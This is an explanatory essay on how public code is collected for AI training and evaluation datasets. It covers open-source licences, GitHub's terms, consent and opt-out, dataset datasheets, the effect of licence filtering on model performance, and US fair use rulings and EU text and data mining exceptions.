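# Licences, platform terms and consent in collecting public code for AI training and evaluation

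## How public code becomes a dataset, and which rules apply to it

A code dataset is a collection of source code that researchers and companies use to train AI models to write software, or to measure how well the models do it. The people who wrote the code mostly published it for other reasons, such as sharing a library or handing in coursework. *CIDR* (2026), a paper that introduces a dataset of industrial code, reviews the main earlier collections and reports that all of them draw only on public open-source repositories on sites such as GitHub or GitLab.

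A repository is the folder that holds a software project, together with the record of changes its contributors have made. Each recorded change is called a commit. A forge is a website that hosts repositories and gives contributors tools for working together, such as an issue tracker for bug reports. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is the best known; others include GitLab, Codeberg and SourceHut. The owner of a repository can keep it private or make it public, and anyone with a browser can read a public one.

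### Copyright and licences

Authors who make their code public keep the copyright in it. By default this copyright is exclusive. According to *No License*, part of the Choose License guide that GitHub set up, nobody else can copy, distribute or modify the work without risking "take-downs, shake-downs, or litigation" unless the author adds a licence. Once other people contribute, the rule binds the original author too, because each contributor holds copyright in what they wrote. Under GitHub's Terms of Service, anyone who adds material to a repository with a licence notice licenses the addition on the same terms, unless a separate agreement provides otherwise. Developers call this convention "inbound=outbound".

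A licence gives anyone permission to use the author's code on stated terms. It is usually in a file named LICENSE at the top level of the repository. Most authors pick a standard text instead of writing their own, and the standard texts differ mainly in what they require of people who redistribute the code.

Permissive licences require the least. The *MIT License*, as published in SPDX's standard list of licences and their short names, lets anyone use, copy, modify, publish, sublicense or sell the software. The only condition is that they include the copyright notice and the permission notice in all copies or substantial portions of the software. A developer can therefore use MIT-licensed code in a commercial program without releasing the program's source.

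Copyleft licences add a duty to share. Blue Oak Council's *The Blue Oak Guide to Copyleft* defines a weak copyleft licence as one that requires people who give copies to others to share their changes and additions to the licensed software. Under the Mozilla Public License, for example, anyone may build a closed product around a licensed component, but if they ship the product with an improved version of the component, they have to release the improvements. Dataset builders have drawn the line between permissive and weak copyleft licences in different places. The first release of BigCode's *The Stack*, a large open training dataset, counted three weak copyleft licences as permissive, including Mozilla's, and the next release left them out.

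Under a strong copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), the duty extends to the whole program. Someone who redistributes a program containing other people's GPL code must offer the entire program under the GPL, including linked libraries, according to FOSSA's *All About Copyleft Licenses*. The duty begins only when someone passes on copies, so running or modifying GPL code in private creates no obligation. In *How to Choose a License for Your Own Work*, the GNU Project, which publishes the GPL, recommends it for most programs.

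Some public code is unlicensed, meaning that it has no licence attached, such as a student's exercise uploaded without a LICENSE file. (Code under the Unlicense is different, because the Unlicense is a standard text by which authors give up their copyright.) GitHub's *Licensing a repository* states that without a licence, authors retain all rights and no one else may reproduce, distribute or adapt their work. Other people may still read the code on GitHub and "fork" it, which means copying it to their own account within GitHub, but they need permission from another source for anything further.

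### Three sources of permission

A collector can look for that permission in three places, and arguments about code datasets often go wrong by mixing them up.

The author's licence is a grant from the copyright holder to everyone. The licence and its conditions apply wherever the code is copied.

Platform terms are a contract between a forge and its users. Under the GitHub terms that took effect on 27 April 2026, authors give GitHub and its affiliates, including Microsoft, the right to copy and analyse their content, and this expressly covers training AI models. The terms give other users only the right to view and fork public repositories, within what the site's functions allow, though authors can grant them more by adopting a licence. A university lab or a rival company that wants to build a dataset does not receive GitHub's broader rights. Unless they specifically provide otherwise, the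 terms leave third parties free to make lawful use of public repositories, but this clause adds no permission of its own, because whether a use is lawful depends on the licence or on copyright law.

The remaining source is exceptions in copyright law, which cover uses that need nobody's permission. Examples are fair use in the United States and the European Union's text and data mining exception, which allows copying for automated analysis, in some cases only if the rightholder has not reserved that right. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (Baack, Biderman and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a meeting of 30 scholars and practitioners. It describes training without the copyright owner's permission as allowed under certain restrictions in the EU and Japan, and as legally more ambiguous in the United States.

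Where a copyright exception applies, the licence hardly matters under copyright law, and a GPL or unlicensed project is as available as an MIT one. Otherwise, an outside collector has no right to copy an unlicensed project into a dataset and may use licensed projects only on the conditions of their licences.

Datasets often carry a licence of their own. In some jurisdictions a compiler gains rights in the arrangement of the material, but Baack and colleagues point out that this does not allow the compiler to change the licence on the material itself. Their example is Dolma, a training dataset that many people believe to be openly licensed because its overall licence is open, although the documents inside it are not openly licensed. Likewise, a file that was under the MIT License in its repository is still under that licence when downloaded as part of a code dataset.

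### Consent, notice and opt-out

Copyright permission determines whether a use infringes, but it doesn't show whether the author knew about the use or agreed to it. Consent means that a person agreed to a use before it began, and a system that requires this agreement is opt-in. Notice means that someone told the person about the use, whether or not the person had any say in it. In an opt-out system, the use goes ahead unless the person objects. An opt-out without notice helps only people who find out about the use on their own.

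A recent change at GitHub shows how the terms combine. In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), dated 25 March, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train AI models on interaction data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant. Interaction data means what users type, what the assistant suggests, and the surrounding code. Users could switch this off in their settings, and anyone who had earlier refused data collection for product improvement remained opted out. Users therefore had 30 days' notice and an opt-out, but GitHub did not require them to opt in.

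Under the terms, opting out stops collection only from that date forward. It does not affect the licence GitHub holds over code in public repositories, which still allows GitHub to train on everything a developer has published there.

Some dataset builders treat consent as separate from legality. Baack and colleagues point out that an action can be legal without being ethical. They recommend giving people easy ways to state their preferences before training starts and a way to have their data removed afterwards.

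### From repositories to a published dataset

Dataset builders everywhere follow much the same steps, and they can complete all of them without contacting the people who wrote the code. They first list candidate repositories, using a search tool or an archive of GitHub activity. They download each repository, often as a snapshot of its current state, and filter the results by licence, programming language, size, and signs of quality such as the number of contributors. Many then remove duplicates, since developers often copy files between projects. The common method groups nearly identical files and keeps one from each group. Finally, they publish the dataset, typically on Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Careful builders also record the repository, commit and licence for every file. The resulting datasets can be very large. The full version of Hugging Face's *The Stack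 v3*, released in July 2026, comes from 224 million repositories.

*Long Code Arena* (Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues, 2024) is a suite of six benchmarks, or sets of test problems, for models that have to work with an entire software project instead of a single file. A team from Delft University of Technology and JetBrains Research, part of a company that makes programming tools, released it in June 2024. The team started with a GitHub search for projects with at least 1,000 commits, 10,000 lines of code and ten contributors, among other thresholds. They kept only projects with permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 and two versions of BSD), which left 4,343 repositories. They downloaded these along with bug reports and proposed changes.

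Most of this material was left out of the published test sets. One benchmark, which asks a model to write a program using a given software library, has 150 example programs from 62 libraries. Another, on writing documentation, has 216 files from 43 repositories. Both also include snapshots of those repositories, so if one file from a project was selected, the rest of the project is in the dataset too. Because repositories needed at least ten contributors to be included, a single project may have ten or more copyright holders.

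A project's licence file plainly covers its code, but it is less clear whether the licence also covers bug reports that users post in the issue tracker. One of the six benchmarks takes its test problems from such reports.

### What the datasheet records

Bogomolov and colleagues documented each of the six datasets in a datasheet. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed this format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, by analogy with the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. A dataset's creators answer questions about why it exists, what it contains, how they collected it and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to read the questions before collecting anything, while they could still change course, and worded them to discourage a bare yes or no. For example, the question about whether people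 were notified of the data collection also asks for the exact language of the notification. A datasheet is the creators' own account, and Gebru and colleagues did not intend it as proof of what a dataset contains.

Four questions in Long Code Arena's datasheets directly concern the people who wrote the code. The answers are worded identically for the library and documentation benchmarks.

Question 29 is whether the data came directly from the individuals. It came from GitHub, which Bogomolov and colleagues describe as a website hosting code and artifacts written by humans. Question 30 is whether anyone notified those individuals. Nobody did, but the team "made sure to only collect the data with permissive licenses" so that others could reuse it. Question 31 is about consent. The team replies, "We did not ask for consent directly", then repeats the point about licences and adds that the collection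 was in line with GitHub's acceptable-use policies, which cover conduct on the site and the use of information taken from it.

Question 32 is whether individuals who consented could later revoke their consent. The team had not asked for consent, so its answer instead refers people to the project's Hugging Face page, which explains how to request removal. JetBrains Research makes the same offer, with a contact address, on the page for the benchmark on repairing failed software builds. In the terms set out above, this is an opt-out, and the people entitled to use it had received no notice.

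Gebru and colleagues let creators skip these questions if a dataset does not relate to people. Bogomolov and colleagues could have done so, since they held that the programmers who wrote the code "are not the focus of the dataset", but they answered anyway. They acknowledged that users might trace the material back to individuals on GitHub and contact them. They expected the impact on those individuals to be limited at most, and conducted no ethical review. Many companies disclose much less. Baack and colleagues describe a trend among AI developers towards saying less about their training data, with the threat of lawsuits as the commonly cited reason.

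The collection thus rests on three grounds: the permissive licence, the platform's rules, and the offer of removal. Later sections test each ground against how training datasets and benchmarks are collected in practice. There are three main views in the debate over these grounds. Some people hold that a permissive licence is enough, because an author who chose it agreed to reuse by anyone who keeps to its conditions. Others hold that copyright law leaves room for training, so anyone may use public code without the author's permission, whatever the licence. A third group holds that collectors should ask authors first, since a programmer who put a library under the MIT License in 2012 was thinking of other programmers and can hardly have agreed to the training of language models.

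## The view that a permissive licence is permission enough

People who hold this view argue that the owner of a project under the MIT or Apache licence deliberately gave rights away, since they could have attached no licence or picked the GPL. They conclude that a collector who uses the code on the stated terms already has permission, and has no more reason to write to the owner than a company that builds the same code into a product.

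In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, a Dutch team (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes the open part of the training data for GPT-NL, a language model that the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs is funding. The team starts from the principle that developers should have permission from copyright holders, and it accepts either written consent or a permissive licence as that permission.

### What the MIT and Apache texts grant

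The MIT licence permits "any person obtaining a copy" of the software "to deal in the Software without restriction", and lists rights such as copying, modifying and selling as examples.

Mitchell (2016), in *The MIT License, Line by Line*, a commentary for programmers, calls the permission to "deal in" the software the most important wording for anyone relying on the licence. Because "deal in" is not a technical term in copyright or patent law, a court would have to ask what the two sides meant by it, and would find the language deliberately broad. That gives the user a strong argument that a particular use is allowed, even one that "clearly didn't occur to either side" when the author granted the licence. Mitchell was writing years before the dispute over code models, but his argument applies unchanged to training.

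Most steps in building a dataset match the examples in the licence. Downloading a repository is copying, cleaning up its files is modifying, and posting the result on Hugging Face is publishing and distributing. Training fits the examples less clearly. The nearest is "use", which Mitchell traces to the patent statute rather than the copyright one, so the argument for training has to rely on the grant's general wording. Mitchell also thinks the list of examples is the worst-drafted part of the licence. The phrase "including without limitation" is meant to stop the examples from narrowing the grant, but a judge who has read them cannot "unsee" them. An author who objected to training could point out that every example is something programmers ordinarily do with a program.

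The Apache licence is longer and more exact. In the text reproduced in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, each contributor gives everyone a "perpetual, worldwide, non-exclusive, no-charge, royalty-free, irrevocable" copyright licence to reproduce the work, prepare derivative works, display and perform it publicly, sublicense it and distribute it. According to *Licence Profile*, a commentary on the Apache text, this list includes all the exclusive rights in the US Copyright Act. That makes the grant far less ambiguous, at least under US law, than the BSD licence's permission for redistribution and use, with or without modification.

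The list matters because copyright gives authors control over only certain acts, such as copying files or making a derivative work (a new work based on an existing one). If training involves any of these acts, the Apache licence permits them, and if it involves none, the developer needs no licence. Lawyers still disagree about whether a trained model is a derivative work of its training data. That question matters to a developer who relies on fair use, but one who trains only on Apache-licensed code has permission either way, provided they keep to the licence's conditions. This is probably the best legal argument for treating a permissive licence as sufficient permission.

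The word "irrevocable" also supports this view. Authors who come to dislike AI training can release their next version under different terms, but they can't take back the rights they gave with the old one.

The permission does come with conditions. The Apache licence requires anyone who redistributes the work or a derivative of it to pass on the licence, mark the files they changed and keep the existing notices. MIT has its own notice condition, and Mitchell stresses that people who ignore the conditions don't get the permission. Dataset publishers can meet these duties by keeping the notices in the files. A later section covers the separate dispute over whether the duties carry over to a model.

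The Apache licence's definition of a contribution also includes material that people send through a project's issue tracker, as long as they intend it for inclusion in the work. A proposed fix pasted into a bug report fits that definition, but a complaint that the program crashes on start-up probably doesn't. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) relied instead on GitHub's terms of service, which they read as placing issues and comments under the repository's licence. On that basis they collected discussions from about 10 million repositories.

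### Licences older than the models

One objection is that most of these authors can't have been thinking about AI. Apache 2.0 came out in January 2004, and the MIT text comes from even older releases by the university.

The usual reply is that the licences name no purposes, so the absence of training means no more than the absence of banking software or video games. An author who picks MIT has already accepted that a competitor may sell a closed product containing their code, and that people they despise may run it. Some authors did want a say over purposes and added a restriction. Mitchell cites the JSON licence, an MIT-style text with an added line requiring that the software be used "for Good, not Evil". He considers it a nuisance, and most lawyers who have to interpret it would agree. Still, it shows that authors could restrict use, and that those who used the standard text did not.

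Kandpal and colleagues concede that an open licence "does not necessarily imply" that the rights holder contemplated training. They reply that most open licences allow for future developments, with wording that lets people exercise the rights in all media and formats "whether now known or hereafter devised". But that wording comes from a Creative Commons licence, one of a family of standard licences for text, images and other creative work, and neither the MIT nor the Apache licence contains it. For code, their reply has to rest on how broadly the licences grant rights.

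A permissive licence seems to give enough permission in most cases, though no reading of the MIT License's phrase "deal in" is certain until a court has ruled on it. It is weaker evidence of consent, because a person can be bound by a broad grant without having agreed, in any ordinary sense, to a use that nobody had yet imagined. This objection loses force with time, since a developer who puts a new project under the MIT License in 2026 has very likely heard that companies train models on public code, and has chosen the licence anyway.

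### Where dataset builders drew the line

BigCode, the research collaboration behind The Stack, is the best-known user of licence filtering, but it never claimed that a permissive licence was permission enough. In its 2022 paper, the team said it wanted to let developers decide whether their code could be used to develop and evaluate models, and described choosing permissively licensed code as a "first step" towards that. Permissive licences restrict reuse the least, so developers who chose them seemed the least likely to object. The team then offered to remove the code of anyone who did.

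BigCode left out GPL code because supporters of copyleft had protested loudly that models, and the code they generate, would violate the terms of their licences. In the same paper, BigCode acknowledged that Matthew Butterick had made the same argument about permissive licences. It used the licence as a rough guide to the author's wishes and expected it to be wrong for some authors.

The team first counted the Mozilla (MPL), Eclipse (EPL) and Lesser GPL (LGPL) licences as permissive, although all three are weak copyleft. It learned of the mistake only after finishing its experiments. For version 1.1, it dropped the code under those licences and replaced its own classification with the Blue Oak Council's. According to the BigCode changelog, this extended the list from fewer than 20 licences in the original paper to 193. Weak copyleft files had made up less than 0.5% of the Python data, and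 the permissive total across the 30 languages in the first release rose from 3.14 to 3.37 terabytes because the longer list included many minor licences.

Other projects have decided which licences to accept based on how they interpret two kinds of condition. Attribution terms require credit to the author. Share-alike terms, the Creative Commons counterpart of copyleft, require people who adapt a work to release the result under the same licence. The Creative Commons licence CC BY has only the attribution condition, while CC BY-SA, which Wikipedia uses, has both.

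Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, sorted their data by legal risk. They accepted public-domain text, and software under the MIT, BSD and Apache licences, and treated any other software as non-permissive. They put text under attribution licences in a separate class and left it out of their main experiments because it is unclear what crediting an author would mean for a model. On one reading, every answer would have to list the sources that contributed most to it. Share-alike text from Wikipedia and Stack Exchange went into the same class, so the share-alike condition did not affect the sorting.

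Min and colleagues treat code more leniently than prose. Like CC BY, the MIT and Apache licences require a form of credit, since users must keep the author's notice. Min and colleagues mention this and call it "debatable" whether the duty still applies when someone uses the code as data. They gave software the benefit of the doubt, partly because they thought fair use strongly protected the use of code, but they did not do the same for CC BY material.

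SILO trains its model only on low-risk data. It keeps riskier material, which can include code under other licences, in a separate store that the model uses when producing an answer. Its operators can delete an item from the store at any time without retraining the model.

Kandpal and colleagues accepted a much wider range of licences. Their Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of text and code from 30 sources, follows the Open Definition, a published standard under which anyone must be free to use, modify and share a work for any purpose. CC BY and CC BY-SA qualify, as do the software licences that the Blue Oak Council certifies, but licences that forbid commercial use or adaptations do not. If a repository contained several licences, all of them had to qualify. Kandpal and colleagues note that giving credit is fairly easy when redistributing a dataset, but tracing a model's output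 back to the works that influenced it remains a research problem. They went ahead anyway, and called the use of openly licensed data a "substantial first step" towards ethical datasets.

GPT-NL has the strictest rule on share-alike licences. To be safe, Van Oort and colleagues assume that a model could be a derivative work of its training data. A model trained on share-alike text would then have to carry the same licence, which could be a problem for a commercial product, so they left out all such text, including Wikipedia. For code, they accept only Apache 2.0, MIT, BSD (two- and three-clause) and the Unlicense, which are in common use and whose terms they judged the easiest to apply to training. They allow CC BY text, and the corpus itself carries a CC BY licence.

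If a model is a derivative work, the notice conditions in the MIT and Apache licences would seem to apply to it too, and dropping share-alike material does not address that. But van Oort and colleagues' caution also rests on a guess about what authors want. Where the law is unclear, they assume that much of the material was not intended for training.

All of these projects accept MIT and Apache code, but they disagree on related questions, and their choices can change a dataset a great deal. Kandpal and colleagues give the example of KL3M, another openly licensed training set, which excludes CC BY-SA material and therefore consists almost entirely of government documents.

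### How much code survives

Whether it is practical for developers to be this selective depends first on how much code remains. BigCode downloaded 137 million GitHub repositories. For 30 popular languages, its licence filter reduced the code from 29.6 terabytes to 3.1, keeping about a tenth of the volume and about a fifth of the files (317 million out of 1.6 billion).

Allowing copyleft code would recover little of what the filter removes. The detection software found no licence in 82% of the repositories, and it found each version of the GPL in less than half a per cent. Some of the 82% will have licences that the software missed, but most of the removed code appears to come from authors who never chose one.

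The losses are uneven across languages. BigCode reported that less than 4% of the code in SQL (a database language), Batchfile (Windows command scripts) and TypeScript (a version of JavaScript) was permissively licensed, against an average of about 10%. The team warned that this could leave those languages under-represented. The table shows the shares calculated from BigCode's totals.

| Language | Permissive share by volume | Permissive share by number of files |
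|---|---|---|
| SQL | 1.3% | 12% |
| TypeScript | 3.2% | 26% |
| Batchfile | 3.2% | 15% |
| JavaScript | 8% | 19% |
| Python | 26% | 22% |
| Go | 44% | 52% |
| Rust | 51% | 49% |
| All 30 languages | 11% | 19% |

The skew looks much smaller in the right-hand column. Over a quarter of TypeScript files were permissive, which is above average. TypeScript's share by volume is so low because its files in the full collection were on average about eight times as large as the permissive ones. Very large files are often machine-generated or hold data, and BigCode removed files over one megabyte when it built the permissive set, which may explain part of the gap. SQL and Batchfile are below average on both measures, though by much less than the 4% figure suggests.

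Accepting more licences doesn't fix the problem. With the longer licence list in version 1.1, the permissive share of SQL rose only to 1.4% by volume, and the amount of TypeScript fell slightly.

### What the loss does to a model

In 2022, BigCode tested the effect of filtering by training models on different selections of Python code. Each model had 350 million parameters (the adjustable numbers it learns), which was small even then, so the scores are now of historical interest. But the experiment directly compared permissive code with code under all licences. Every model had the same design and processed about 236 billion tokens (short pieces of text) during training.

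The team used two benchmarks of short Python problems, HumanEval (164 problems) and MBPP (500 in its test set). The models wrote 200 programs for each problem, and the team ran each program against tests to estimate "pass@k", the percentage of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

| Python training data | HumanEval pass@1 | HumanEval pass@100 | MBPP pass@1 | MBPP pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
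| All licences | 13.11 | 36.67 | 17.41 | 53.59 |
| Permissive only | 10.99 | 27.21 | 11.60 | 44.99 |
| All licences, near-duplicates removed | 16.60 | 44.00 | 22.99 | 61.00 |
| Permissive only, near-duplicates removed | 13.94 | 37.00 | 15.94 | 54.69 |

BigCode emphasised that a model trained only on permissively licensed code could match earlier models. After BigCode removed near-duplicates from the training data, its model scored 37.00 on HumanEval with 100 attempts per problem. OpenAI's Codex had scored 36.27 at a similar size, and another research group's CodeGen had scored 35.19.

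But the comparison with other groups' models mixes the effect of licences with the effect of better data cleaning. The comparison within the table is more informative, and there filtering by licence clearly lowered scores. After near-duplicates were removed, the permissive model's pass@1 score was 16% lower than the all-licence model's on HumanEval and 31% lower on MBPP. Cleaning made up for much of this, since the permissive model trained without near-duplicates did about as well at 100 attempts as the all-licence model trained with them. But a developer willing to use all the code can remove duplicates too.

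The team discovered late that some training files contained the benchmark problems. When it removed those files and trained again, the scores barely changed, though the gap on HumanEval at 100 attempts grew from 7 points to 9.5. The choice of Python limits the result more. A quarter of Python code remains after filtering, well above the average by volume, so the experiment is weak evidence about languages that lose more. Every model also trained for equally long, so the permissive one repeated its smaller set of files more often, which probably explains some of its lower score.

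Three years later Kandpal and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models called Comma on the Common Pile, one on a trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. They compared them with models of the same size and training budget whose developers had not restricted themselves to openly licensed data. With ten attempts per problem, the one-trillion-token Comma scored 36.5 on HumanEval, while the best of its five comparison models scored 27.6. On MBPP it was narrowly ahead, at 35.5 against 33.9. The two-trillion-token version scored 44.2 on HumanEval and 41.5 on MBPP, well above Meta's Llama 2 (26.1 and 28.5) and about level with DeepSeekLLM (43.1 and 43.8).

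Filtering did not appear to reduce these models' coding ability, but the comparison is inexact because the rivals dated from 2023 and 2024 and had been trained on different mixtures of text and code. About 13% of Comma's training mixture was source code, and the team had selected files that were well documented and useful for teaching. Those choices may explain the lead better than the licences do. Comma was also far behind the best models of its time. Qwen3 8B, which Alibaba had trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored 94.5 on HumanEval. Kandpal and colleagues included it for reference and warned against a direct comparison, because Qwen3's training budget was at least 18 times as large as Comma's.

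They also ran a stricter test, using 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training data. The model trained on the Common Pile averaged 40.8 across seven benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. One trained on FineWeb, a leading collection of web text with no licence restriction, averaged 43.7. None of the benchmarks involved writing code, so the three-point difference measures the effect of giving up ordinary web pages and leaves the effect of giving up unlicensed code unknown.

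Code may be the easiest material to collect without permission problems, since so many programmers use standard licences. Min and colleagues found that a model restricted to low-risk text performed much worse, but mainly on subjects that such text hardly covers. Their collection had few books and little news, but it had 58.9 billion tokens of code, compared with 32.6 billion in the Pile, a popular training set with no licence filter. However, quality filters can remove most of the code that passes a licence test. Kandpal and colleagues began with 4.8 terabytes of openly licensed code and discarded about 95% of it, keeping 0.26 terabytes for training.

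More recently, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) also found, in *MixtureVitae*, that "permissive-first" training data, with plenty of worked instructions and reasoning, can produce competitive models. Their policy was looser than GPT-NL's, though, because they gave priority to permissive sources and sorted the data into tiers by risk.

The Stack has grown with the demand for data. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the part meant for training went from roughly 200 billion tokens in the original release to 550 billion in 2024 and about 4.9 trillion in the third version. That version's training set includes files in which the detection tools found no licence. Unless the tools missed a permissive licence, anyone who trains on those files needs another justification.

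## The view that public code may be used without the author's permission

Using code that has no licence requires a justification other than the author's permission, and copyright law may provide one. Some people argue that authors have no legal right to forbid training, so a developer may train on any code it can lawfully read, whatever the licence.

### Training on everything public

OpenAI and GitHub took this approach in 2021 with Codex, a model that writes code, and Copilot, which GitHub built on it. OpenAI's paper on Codex described collecting Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories. The filters it listed removed files that looked machine-generated or had very long lines, but none concerned licences. A group of programmers later sued both companies and Microsoft, alleging that they had trained on all available public GitHub repositories. A federal appeals court ruled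 against the programmers in September 2026. Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, explains that the appeal was about missing author names and copyright notices. The ruling did not decide whether the training itself was lawful.

When GitHub launched Copilot, it defended training on public code as fair use. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites a statement of this position by Nat Friedman, then GitHub's chief executive. OpenAI had already told the US Patent and Trademark Office that training AI systems is fair use under current law.

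### How fair use works

A US judge decides whether a use is fair by weighing four factors from the Copyright Act:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copied work
3. how much of the work the user copied
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

On the first factor, judges mostly ask whether the use is "transformative", which roughly means that it has a different purpose from the original. Henderson and colleagues give the example of Google Books, where people read the originals from cover to cover but use Google's copies to search for a passage. The fourth factor is mainly about whether people will use the new product in place of the old work. No formula combines the four factors, and the person who did the copying has to prove that it was fair.

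### The rulings so far

In June 2025, two judges of the same federal trial court in California issued the first rulings on generative AI, both in cases about books.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued over books that Anthropic had used to train its Claude models. In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found the training "exceedingly transformative" and a fair use. He did so even though he accepted that Anthropic had copied each book many times during training, and assumed that the models had memorised the books almost word for word. He reasoned that authors can't stop people from learning from their books, and saw no reason to treat a model differently when it passed no copies on to users. The authors hadn't alleged that it did, and Alsup wrote that the case would be different if it had. Anthropic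 had also downloaded millions of pirated copies of books to keep in a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use.

Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria decided *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), in which thirteen authors sued Meta for training its Llama models on their books. Meta won, but Chhabria thought Alsup had brushed aside the most important factor, harm to the market. A model can produce endless competing books without copying a sentence from the books it was trained on, and Chhabria expected this "market dilution" to make training without permission illegal in many cases. Chauvet and Lam (2025), in *Second District Court Finds Fair Use in Evaluating Use of Copyrighted Works*, explain that because he found Meta's use highly transformative, the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm, but they had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. Chhabria stressed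 that his ruling affected only those thirteen authors and did not make Meta's training lawful in general.

These are trial court decisions, which don't bind judges in other cases. Forum posts sometimes call them Supreme Court rulings, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on AI training.

The US Copyright Office, which advises Congress but can't bind the courts, also gave no general answer. Its May 2025 report concluded that some training uses may qualify as fair use and others may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

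The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. Ross Intelligence had built a search tool for lawyers using about 25,000 practice questions with graded answers. Contractors had based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's research service. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case", in which a company copied material to compete directly with its owner.

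Ross argued that its customers never saw the headnotes, because it used them only in training. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the judges gave this argument little weight. Both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law, so the judges considered Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

The table shows which side each factor favoured in the three cases. The column for *Bartz* covers only the copies Anthropic made for training.

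| Factor | *Bartz* | *Kadrey* | *Ross*, on appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Nature of the work | Authors | Authors | Ross, slightly |
| Amount copied | Anthropic | Meta | Thomson Reuters |
| Market effect | Anthropic | Meta, for lack of evidence | Thomson Reuters |
| Outcome | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

Lawyers disagree about how widely *Ross* applies. The tool only returned passages from existing court opinions and generated no text of its own. *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) notes that it also competed more directly with its source than the models of Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI do. Copyright owners still hope to use the ruling against those companies, as the title of *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) shows. The next test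 may come in New York, where OpenAI has asked a judge to rule in its favour without a trial.

### The four factors applied to code

No court has decided whether training on code is fair use, so any answer has to be inferred from these cases and older ones about software.

The second fair use factor should favour the use of code more than the use of novels. Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, but not ideas or methods of operation, and much of a program follows from the job it has to do. Two programmers who each write a Python function to average a list of numbers may well produce the same three lines. When there are only a few ways to express an idea, US courts won't protect the expression either, a rule called merger. The remaining protection, which lawyers call thin, mostly covers what the author was free to choose, such as how to organise a large program.

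Courts have therefore allowed a good deal of copying between software companies. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), Accolade copied whole Sega games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The court found this fair because Accolade had no other way to get at the functional parts, which copyright doesn't protect. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court allowed Google to copy about 11,500 lines of the Java programming interface for its Android phones. Henderson and colleagues explain that the lines were a small part of the whole and that Google had made something transformative with them. Those who defend training argue similarly that a developer copies programs so that a model can learn how programming works, and that nobody owns that knowledge.

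The Third Circuit read the software cases more narrowly. As Brinsa describes the opinion, those cases allow copying that is necessary to reach unprotected elements, and Ross's copying was not necessary. Ross could have written its questions from ten million court opinions that were free to use, but using the headnotes was quicker. The judges wrote, "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, has asked the New York court not to rely on *Google v. Oracle* or the reverse-engineering cases in the case against OpenAI.

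This reading could weaken developers' case on the third factor. They copy entire files, which Alsup accepted as part of training, but an author could argue that copying GPL and unlicensed projects was merely convenient because plenty of permissively licensed code was available. The developer might cite BigCode's finding that Python models trained only on permissive code scored lower, although a lower score hardly proves that the other code was necessary. Alsup didn't require such proof. He acknowledged that Anthropic could have trained its models without any books, at greater expense, and still ruled in its favour.

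The first factor depends on how a judge describes the purpose. The purposes look quite different if the judge says that a date-handling library handles dates inside other programs and a coding model writes whatever its user asks for. But a programmer who gets a date function from the model may no longer need the library, which makes the case look more like *Ross*.

Market harm is hard to show for code that people give away. Its authors have few sales to lose, and Judge Chhabria held that the plaintiffs in *Kadrey* were not entitled to the market for licensing their books as training data. The Copyright Alliance disagrees and argues that robust markets for such licences exist. The best claim probably belongs to companies that publish a library under the GPL and sell a separate licence to customers who want to keep their own source closed. If models can write replacements on demand, some of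 those customers will stop paying.

These points suggest that a developer who trains privately on public code has a reasonable fair use defence in the United States, and a stronger one than they would have for training on novels. *Ross* makes that defence less secure for a product that competes with the code used to train it. Public code also mostly avoids the problem Anthropic had with its library, because the authors put it online for anyone to read.

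None of the three rulings supports distributing complete files to the public, as a research group does when it posts millions of them for download. In *Bartz*, Alsup relied on the fact that the company had not released its training copies to the public. A group that publishes a dataset therefore needs a licence more than a company that trains on the same files and releases only a model.

### The European mining exceptions

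The EU has written its exceptions into legislation. Its 2019 copyright directive defines text and data mining as automated analysis of digital material to generate information such as patterns, trends and correlations. The directive predates the current models, and lawyers have argued over whether training counts as mining. The EU's AI Act of 2024 treats the directive's opt-out as relevant to model providers, which suggests that lawmakers thought training did count.

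Article 3 of the directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as universities and libraries, carry out scientific research by mining anything they can lawfully access. Rightholders can't opt out or remove this right by contract. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, including commercial ones, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved the right "in an appropriate manner". For online material, the directive gives machine-readable means as an example.

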